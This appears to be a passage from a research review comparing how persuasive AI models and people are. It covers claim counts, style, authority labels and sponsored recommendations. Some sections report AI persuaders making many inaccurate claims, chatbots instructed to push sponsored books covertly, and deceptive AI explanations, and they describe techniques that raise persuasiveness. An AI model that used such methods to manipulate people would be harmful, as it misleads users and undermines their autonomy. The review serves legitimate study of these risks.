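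The choice of human interviewers would matter as much as it did in the persuasion contests. They should have interviewing experience, time to practise, and a bonus for each false detail that a witness accepts. Using text would make the labels believable, but the interviewers couldn't use their voice and presence, which may be what made people more misleading than robots. Testing that would require a second version with speech.

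### How many people it would need

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. In the MIT experiment, the generative chatbot produced about 0.5 more false memories per person than the scripted one. A human interviewer would also give feedback, so the difference between a person and an AI is likely to be smaller. Half the MIT difference, or 0.25 false memories out of five, is a plausible target.

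The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the MIT experiment, the standard deviation for both chatbot groups was about 1.25. Dividing that by a difference of 0.25 gives 5, which squared is 25. With unrounded values for 1.96 and 0.84, the first part of the formula comes to about 15.7, so each group needs 393 people.

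| Difference in false memories, out of 5 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (generative chatbot compared with the form) | 45 |
| 0.50 | 99 |
| 0.25 | 393 |
| 0.125 | 1,570 |

An experiment with groups of 50, like the MIT one, would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 between a person and an AI. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the two have equal influence.

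Researchers should also plan for the possibility that AI and people are equally suggestive. They can support that conclusion with an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (Xie, 2026) illustrates the need for such a test. Xie reanalysed two experiments, with 787 and 860 participants, on whether it mattered to mock jurors that a prison recommendation came from a judge or an AI. Neither experiment had originally found a significant effect. Equivalence testing showed that any effect was negligible in one experiment, but the result for the other was inconclusive.

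If the true difference is zero, each group needs 429 people for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is smaller than 0.25 in either direction. Using human interviewers raises this number. Some will be better at misleading witnesses than others, so ten witnesses with the same interviewer provide less information than ten with different interviewers. If 2% of the variation in false memories comes from the choice of interviewer, the number rises by a factor of 1 + (9 × 0.02), or 1.18, to about 510, which would mean 51 interviewers with ten witnesses each.

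The free interviews would therefore need about 510 people with a human interviewer and 510 with an AI, with each group split evenly between the two labels. The scripted interviews would need 429 people for each label. If 3% of participants failed to return after a week, as in the MIT experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,940 people, less than a third of the number of recipients in the contests with debaters and canvassers. Testing whether the label changes the AI's lead by 0.25 would require about four times as many free interviews.

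## How much of the advantage comes from the amount of information

In the contests with debaters, AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. AI may therefore have won because it gave the recipient more facts than a person can type in the same conversation. To test this, researchers use the claim count, the number of checkable factual statements a persuader makes in one conversation, whether true or false. "The monarchy costs each taxpayer about £1 a year" counts as a claim, but "the monarchy holds the country together" does not.

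### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

Much of the evidence comes from experiments without human persuaders. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. Its three experiments involved 42,357 different people, though the paper reports 76,977 participants because many people took part more than once. They talked with an AI for nine minutes on average.

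| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
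| Information about the recipient | 0.4 |

The first row shows the effect of model size, because larger models take more computing power to train. Larger models were reliably more persuasive among the open models, which the researchers had all trained in the same way to hold conversations, but size made no reliable difference among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both of which are probably much larger. It was also more persuasive than its earlier version, which is probably the same size, so the improvement most likely came from post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text.

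The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training to make models more persuasive. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations did not reliably help. The other method used a second AI, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

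Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model did. An AI told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Six other strategies were less effective than supplying information. Two of the six, fitting the argument to the recipient's moral values and drawing out the recipient's own views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction. These two might work better for a human persuader, since people may find an AI's interest in their feelings less convincing.

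Personal information had a small effect. None of the three ways of using it that were tested, including giving the AI the person's own explanation of their opinion, added more than a point. Unlike the live debates with GPT-4, these experiments were large enough to show that personal data helps, though much less than many people feared.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to find 466,769 factual claims in the AI persuaders' messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their average counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's (1 would be a perfect correlation). When the researchers compared the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions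 of AI they tested, and 75% among versions of commercial models.

The amount of information explains little of the reward model's effect. The reward model made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest presumably came from other qualities of the replies it chose, perhaps more relevant facts or clearer wording.

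Later results with the same instruction are also mixed. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models either the information instruction or a plain request to persuade. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, AI given the information instruction raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain request. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. Across the two issues, the instruction clearly made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while the gains for Claude and Grok were under one point. The instruction may add little for some newer models because they already supply plenty of facts, but that would not explain why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

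Newer models seem to make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model, compared with an average of 0.70 in the *Science* experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, but the *Science* average may also be lower because it includes small models and instructions that did not ask for facts. If models released since 2024 do supply more information, this could help explain why AI began to outperform people in later studies.

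### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had another AI check each claim against the web and score its accuracy from 0 to 100. 81% of claims scored above 50, which they counted as accurate. Some of the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When told to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The same instruction to supply information lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

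The researchers then used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the AI model used, its training and its instructions. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all the conversations. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. The *Science* experiments offer some support for this. Versions of AI that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. Telling one model to use invented information did not make it more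 persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

False claims can still make an AI more persuasive if they add to the amount of information and nobody notices that they are false. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that recipients could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, with a correlation of 0.05. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less, so recipients had good reason to trust some more than others, but they had only a few minutes and no particular reason to check. In the quiz experiment, by contrast, people had a bonus at stake and followed Claude less after catching a false argument.

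### An AI held to human speed

The most direct test of the information explanation came after the first contest, when Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The software delayed each reply by a varying amount, about 92 seconds on average.

Controlling the length was harder because models often didn't keep to their word limits, so the researchers adjusted each model's limit daily to bring its overall average closer to the debaters' 51 words. The formula was (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations would get a new limit of (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words.

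The limited AI's replies averaged about 55 words. Its conversations had almost as many turns as the unlimited AI's (6.4 versus 6.5), so it wrote roughly 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900. The limits also reduced the number of claims it made from about 37 to about 12.

Limiting the length and speed of AI's replies cut its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. This is strong evidence that most of that lead depended on length, speed or both. The researchers imposed the two limits together, so they can't tell which mattered more. A fuller test would include an AI that gives long replies after a delay and another that gives short replies immediately.

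The limits also affected more than just the amount of information. Recipients' ratings of the AI's arguments fell by 11.8 points out of 100, as did their ratings of how much they had learned. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment of the conversation by 6.4, although the AI seemed more human to them. The bigger fall in the two ratings related to information supports the information explanation. But recipients also spent nearly ten minutes of each conversation waiting for replies, which may have bored them or given them time to think of objections. People who receive a long reply all at once have more to answer and less time to prepare.

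### What coaching changed

The eight hours of coaching also tested the explanation, because the debaters could study an opponent that relied heavily on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the debaters' messages were about ten words (19%) longer after the coaching. The debaters also made 1.6 more claims per conversation (54%), which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five.

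This was a large change for the debaters, but AI still made about eight times as many claims as they did. Better coaching might have helped them choose stronger facts, but it could not have enabled them to type five times as many words. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims they made after coaching would add about half a point. Their 1.0-point improvement (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5) is consistent with the information explanation, but also with coaching having no effect.

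### Can claim counts account for AI's lead?

Among 13 groups of human persuaders and versions of AI from the first two experiments, those that made more claims were also more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report an R² of 0.89, meaning that a straight line through the 13 averages accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. They plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. When they counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did, which is evidence that long replies don't persuade by length alone.

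The R² of 0.89 comes from only 13 group averages. The groups that made more claims also wrote more and usually replied faster, and some used newer models or had more skilled people. Any of these differences could have produced a similar relationship. The relationship was just as strong among the four human groups alone, but if claims had no bearing on persuasion, four points would still fit a line that closely about 6% of the time. A pattern among groups also doesn't show that a particular recipient would have changed their mind further after hearing more claims.

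The researchers also used individual conversations to ask whether AI would still lead if it made the same number of claims as people. In simplified form, their calculation was:

opinion afterwards = baseline + a × log(claims) + b × (1 for a human persuader, 0 for AI)

The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the recipient's prior opinion. Leaving out the limited AI, they estimated that AI's lead over people shrank to 0.9 points when both made the same number of claims, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.0. A lead that small could be due to chance, although the interval still allows for one of up to 3 points.

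This calculation is less reliable than a randomised comparison because the researchers randomised which persuader each person talked to, but not how many claims the persuader made. An interested person may ask more questions, hear more claims in reply and be easier to persuade anyway. Conversations with human persuaders also rarely contained close to 37 claims, so the comparison at equal counts depends partly on the logarithmic curve having the right shape.

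The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the limited AI does not fit the curve well. It made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made four or five, yet they were equally persuasive. When the researchers included the limited AI in the calculation, b rose to 1.4, meaning that people were slightly more persuasive than AI at the same claim count (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Perhaps the debaters chose or used facts better, or perhaps the delays made the AI less persuasive for reasons unrelated to facts.

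### Fewer claims with the same effect

An experiment on conspiracy theories raises more doubts about how much the amount of information matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then talk with GPT-4, which tried to change their minds. The researchers varied GPT-4's instructions among 1,290 believers.

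With the standard instructions, GPT-4 wrote 1,226 words and made 26.2 claims per conversation, and it reduced belief by 10.9 points. When told to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words, made 17.7 claims and reduced belief by 13.8 points. The larger reduction could be due to chance, but there was no sign that cutting a third of the claims weakened the effect.

If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the *Science* experiments, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. After adjustment for initial beliefs, Costello and colleagues' interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes a loss that large. If each further claim adds less than the one before, the expected loss is smaller and could fall within the interval. The brief replies were also nearly 200 words each, which is long by human standards, so the result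 does not contradict the much larger effect of limiting AI to 55 words and delaying its responses.

Removing most of the facts did make a clear difference. In another group, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. GPT-4 used stories and emotional appeals instead, and made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups. The instructions also ruled out reasoning and sources, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of facts. But GPT-4 built as much rapport as under the standard instructions, so rapport alone was not enough to produce the full effect. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lin and others in which AI canvassers were far less persuasive about the Canadian and Polish elections when they could not use factual claims.

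A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. A single message written for the individual had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58% to 101%). Conversations had a larger advantage in the *Science* experiments, where 200-word messages moved people 6 or 7 points and conversations moved them about 3 points more. Those messages did not respond to the individual's reasons. They were also much shorter than a conversation, so some of the advantage may have come from the amount of information.

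### Three ways more claims could persuade

The simplest possibility is that each claim adds some influence. Someone considering a higher pension age might be moved a little by a figure on life expectancy and a little more by one on the cost of pensions. This would explain why the limited AI became so much less persuasive, but it fits less easily with the brief version of GPT-4, which made a third fewer claims with no visible loss of influence.

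Another possibility is that most claims have no effect, but each has a small chance of answering the doubt that matters to a particular person. If that chance is 5% and the claims are independent, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. Each extra claim adds less than the one before, as seems to happen in the experiments. A persuader who knew which claim would work would need only one, which may be why a short reply tailored to someone's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory could work as well as a long one. Costello and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the right evidence matters more than the amount.

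The third possibility is that people take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. In a 1984 experiment by psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students who would not be affected by a proposed exam were swayed mainly by the number of arguments they read, while those who would have to take it paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. Most recipients in the AI experiments had little at stake, and they could barely tell true claims from false ones. Both observations fit this explanation, but confident wording could also make a case seem strong without adding any information.

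An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by giving everyone the same number of claims and varying how many address the recipient's own doubts. If claims simply add up, or if people respond to the number itself, relevance should make little difference. To distinguish those two, researchers could add true but irrelevant claims, which should persuade people only if they respond to quantity. People could compete with AI more easily if its advantage comes from addressing doubts than if it comes from quantity. A debater could prepare for the most common doubts and learn to recognise them, but no debater can type 1,900 words in a 14-minute conversation.

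## The effects of fluent style and perceived authority

Two persuaders who give the same facts can differ in how convincing they are, because one writes text that is easier to read, sounds more certain, or has a reputation for expertise. Descriptions of chatbots as "fluent" or "authoritative" tend to merge these qualities, even though the qualities can conflict. For example, long words slow readers down but may make the writer seem better informed, and experts often sound less certain than amateurs.

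### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which people read and understand a message. Much of the interest in it comes from the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave students 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart, and asked how likely each was to be true. The average rating of the 20 statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.7 out of 7, while the ratings of new statements did not rise.

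Repetition makes a statement easier to read, but it also makes it familiar, and people may assume they heard it somewhere reliable. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested ease of reading without repetition. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or nearly faded into it. People judged the clearly visible statements true slightly more often. Ease of reading can therefore affect belief by itself, although few participants probably knew much about Osorno.

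In the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's text was harder to read than the human persuaders' text, which is evidence against the idea that AI has an advantage over people because its text is easier to read. Claude's sentences averaged 10.9 words, and the humans' averaged 5.4. Difficult words made up about 25% of Claude's text and 17% of the humans'. Flesch-Kincaid, one of the readability formulas the researchers used, adds 0.39 of an American school year for each extra word per sentence, so sentence length alone made Claude's text about two school years harder.

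These formulas measure words and sentences, not how easily people understood them. A misspelt five-word message scores as very easy, although a tidy eleven-word sentence may take less effort to follow. Repetition doesn't explain Claude's lead either. About 44.5% of the words in its messages had appeared in an earlier message to the same person, compared with 43.4% for the human persuaders. A newer Claude model counted more repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices in Claude 3.5's text, but Liu and colleagues suspect that these made people more wary.

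Difficult text might persuade by making its author seem clever. In an experiment where GPT-4 and people tried to influence decisions such as whether to become vegan, GPT-4 used more long words (seven letters or more) than people did. One of the researchers suggests in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) that this "perhaps made it seem more authoritative". But GPT-4 also wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, recommended particular vegan brands and agreed with people more often, so the long words may have contributed nothing.

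### Changing the style but not the arguments

To test the effect of style, researchers have to vary it while keeping the arguments the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) did this in *Personalized to Persuade* with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had found risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which gave everyone the same pre-written counterarguments. Afterwards, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

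Half the participants had a warm assistant, which praised their questions and used emojis, and half had a neutral one. Within each half, some received explanations tailored to their job, studies or hobbies, and the rest received untailored ones. The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts. Adding both made it 3.6 points less effective than the neutral, untailored assistant, a difference that could be due to chance.

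Warmth and tailoring both made the answers easier to read, yet the most persuasive assistant was the one with neither. This is some evidence against fluency as an explanation. However, tailoring also added about 21 words of analogies that had no bearing on the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant. Both effects were also smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so another team might not find them.

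### Emphatic words

Speakers signal confidence partly through word choice. Hedges such as "maybe" weaken a claim, boosters such as "deeply" strengthen it, and maximizers such as "completely" or "totally" strengthen it as much as possible. Liu and colleagues counted all three in the quiz conversations and found that Claude used fewer hedges and fewer boosters than the human persuaders, but more maximizers.

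They then estimated how much of Claude's lead each feature accounted for. To do this, they multiplied the extra amount of the feature in Claude's text by the rise in compliance associated with each unit of it. For maximizers, these values were about 0.15 and 10.4, which gives an indirect effect of about 1.5 percentage points. In a joint model that also included word count, boosters, hedges and emotional tone, the effect was 1.4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.7), or about 18% of Claude's lead. No other feature had a significant indirect effect.

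In the joint model, word count accounts for 4.8 points, more than three times as much as emphatic wording. That estimate has a very wide interval, from −1.4 to 10.9, because Claude wrote so much more than people that the model can hardly separate the effect of writing a lot from the effect of being Claude.

The researchers also randomised who argued but not how emphatically they wrote. A persuader may write "definitely" when they have a strong argument, in which case the argument could explain why they were persuasive. The count of maximizers, words such as "definitely" and "completely", also ignored context, so it would have included "not completely". DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

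In the contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer emphatic words (maximizers and boosters) and fewer hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not reduce AI's lead in persuasion, so emphatic wording can't be a general explanation of why AI persuades better than people.

Both findings could be right. Quiz takers often had little information, so a partner who sounded certain gave them a clue, whereas recipients in the contests had longer conversations and dozens of factual claims to consider. The models were also different. But Liu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about confidence, because it depends on one class of word in one type of conversation.

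Yazan and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered people's trust in the answers and their agreement with them. An AI that never admits doubt may therefore have more influence than one that does. But people can also leave out their doubts, so this gives AI an advantage only if people admit doubt more often than AI does.

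### Believing that the persuader is an AI

The same words may have a different effect if people believe a machine wrote them. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and a colleague told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and tried to change the participant's mind. People who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded more.

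They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Arguing makes people think up reasons for what they already believe, which can strengthen the belief. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed or "hard-coded". Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't try when they think they can't.

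Three further tests support this explanation. AI's advantage shrank in one test when researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and in another when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. In the third, it disappeared when participants read a message they could not reply to. If people had simply considered AI more expert, its message should have kept an advantage even without the chance to reply. The experiments are therefore good evidence that it can matter whether people believe a message comes from an AI or a person, but they suggest that the effect comes more from reduced resistance than from authority.

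The live debates with GPT-4 provided similar tentative evidence. According to the magazine Reason, participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who believed they were debating a person. But the participants were guessing, and an impressive argument may have led some of them to guess that an AI wrote it.

Other experiments with randomised labels have not found the same advantage. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert wrote it, and gave a third no information about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Messages labelled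 as AI-written raised it by 1.0 point less than those labelled as human-written (95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more), so any advantage for the AI label must have been very small.

Both labels claimed expertise, so if that claim mattered, the labelled messages should have been more persuasive than the unlabelled ones. The expert AI label added 0.1 points (−1.7 to 2.0) compared with no label. Most participants who saw a label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. However, Gallegos and colleagues chose messages full of evidence, and readers may care less about an author's standing when they can see the evidence.

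Since nobody could reply to these messages, the result is consistent with Tomaino's. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) used conversation, a harder test, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. They described the model as either an AI or an "expert", and gave it either a neutral or a human-like tone. Neither the description nor the tone significantly affected how far belief fell.

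They report that the data favour a model without identity or tone by about 500,000 to 1 over a fuller model that includes both, along with every interaction between identity, tone and type of belief. The calculation penalises the fuller model for all of these terms, so the figure overstates the evidence against an effect of identity alone. The label also didn't convince everyone. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to judge. Leaving out the suspicious participants did not change the result. Participants used connecting words typical of argument about equally often under both labels, which doesn't fit the idea that people always argue less with an AI.

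*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse of Tomaino's result. In the experiment, a chatbot discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The researchers expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people knew their partner was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a student, journalist or trainee social worker. Participants considered the supposed human more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. There was no clear difference in how much they argued back.

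This gap is less certain than it looks because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those given the human label, and had no matching reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. The doubters resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but people who distrust their partner may well be harder to persuade. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would cut the human label's effect to about 9 points, and its lead over the AI label could then be due to chance.

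| Experiment | What the AI wrote about | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions, in conversation | AI |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policies, in a single message | No clear difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs, in conversation | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Covid-19 conspiracy theories, in conversation | Person |

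The importance of the topic may explain some of the disagreement. People argue about morning exercise mainly as a pastime, and they may lose interest once they think the other side can't be persuaded. Someone who believes that a government lied about a pandemic has more reason to defend that belief against anyone, and to care whose side their conversation partner is on. No experiment has yet varied both importance and label.

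Studies that ask people for their opinion of a message often find more prejudice against AI than studies that measure persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, especially a human expert. People can dislike the idea of an AI author and still change their minds as much as they would for a human author.

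### Damaging an AI's credibility

A source's credibility depends on whether people think it is on their side, as well as on its expertise. For AI, seeming to be on their side appears to matter more than an expert label. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to correct the belief in three rounds of conversation.

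Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). A warning that mentioned bias but no party reduced persuasion significantly less, so participants were reacting more to ChatGPT's supposed alignment with the opposing party than to its supposed unreliability.

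The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%. People selected for holding a strong opinion tend to give a milder answer the second time even if nobody persuades them, and there was no control group without the conversation to measure this. If 0.2 of the 1.20-point fall would have happened anyway, the warning removed about a third of the real effect.

Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. As in Tomaino's experiments, an AI persuaded less when people argued back, although here they argued because they distrusted it. GPT-4.1 still kept most of its influence, even over people who had just read that it favoured their opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a human persuader under the same warning, so they can't show whether AI benefits from seeming less partisan than people. It may have that advantage for now, since few participants who read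 no warning had strong views about ChatGPT's politics.

### Advice that contradicts experts

The flood-barrier experiment set an AI assistant against human experts. Yazan and colleagues found that 54% to 60% of participants who first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert.

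The design doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The experts wrote a single assessment and had no chance to reply, while the assistant spoke last, answered questions and encouraged participants to reconsider the budget. Everyone who used the assistant heard new arguments, so some would have changed their minds no matter who made them. Comparing the assistant with a human critic who used the same counterarguments, or testing an AI that defended the budget against human critics, would show how much of the change was due to AI. The city was also fictional, so a wrong decision had no real consequences for participants.

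Participants who thought the assistant more competent were more likely to follow its advice, but they rated its competence after deciding, so following the advice may have raised their ratings. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted its competence less but followed it more, which is hard to reconcile with simple deference.

Studies of deceptive explanations come closer to separating the effect of an AI's authority from the effect of its arguments. In a 2025 experiment with 1,192 people, Valdemar Danry and colleagues had an AI classify news headlines as true or false, sometimes wrongly. A wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more when the AI added a deceptive explanation than when it gave the verdict alone. People who saw only the verdict could rely only on the AI's authority, so the difference measures what the explanation added. Participants found explanations less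 credible when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. So they were paying some attention to the content, and a false explanation had more effect if it was coherent.

### Sponsored recommendations

Knowing that an adviser has a motive ought to weaken its authority. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this by letting 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a shopper with no preference for them would choose one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

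| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

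Most people noticed no promotion, which gave them an accuracy score of zero. The warning and labels together lowered the rate of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points. The margin of error is about 7 points, so they may have had no effect or lowered the rate by as much as 12 points. Even with a 12-point reduction, people would have chosen sponsored books more than twice as often as expected by chance.

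The chatbot that only showed sponsored books first did not do significantly better than the search page, which suggests that people don't simply take whatever an AI puts in front of them. Their choices changed because of what the chatbot wrote about the books. Instructing a chatbot to be subtle and hide its attempt to persuade reduced its influence by about 20 points.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot. This included the group that had seen the sponsorship labels throughout, so some of them had probably paid the labels little attention. The experiment did not include human booksellers, who might have sold just as many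 sponsored books while wearing a badge that disclosed their commission.

### Credibility and memory

Memory researchers have long tested whether people resist false details from a source they doubt. In 1980, David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw found that misleading information about a car accident lost its effect when participants believed it came from the driver responsible. In 1987, Vicki Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth found that misleading questions about a filmed crime distorted people's reports only when they thought the questioner knew about the crime.

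Shao found no such protection in people's ratings of their interviewers, which were unrelated to how accurately people remembered the story. Some of the interview questions stated a falsehood and others only implied one. Both kinds made people more likely to misremember the story in the way the question suggested, but only the stated falsehoods lowered the interviewer's ratings.

The results don't contradict each other, because the older studies changed what people believed about the source, while Shao measured opinions that people formed for themselves. A witness may also think an interviewer is pleasant and honest without assuming that the interviewer knows what happened, and that assumption was what mattered in the crime study. If Smith and Ellsworth's finding extends to AI, the most dangerous phrase in the mock police interview may have been the chatbot's reference to "the records we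 have", which presented it as better informed than the witness.

That remains a guess, because Chan and colleagues did not separately test the chatbot's claim to hold records. The scripted chatbot had the police label but did not produce significantly more false memories than a form, so a title alone may not be enough. The generative chatbot also repeated each false detail, which could have contributed through the illusory truth effect. A study could separate the two influences by giving witnesses the same replies with and without the claim to hold records, and with each detail mentioned once or three times.

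### How to isolate authority

Experiments so far show that people resist an AI more when they think it favours their political opponents, but not that people are more easily persuaded because they consider AI an expert. The cleanest test of an expert label found almost no effect. The clearest advantage for an AI label seems to come from people's reluctance to argue with a machine.

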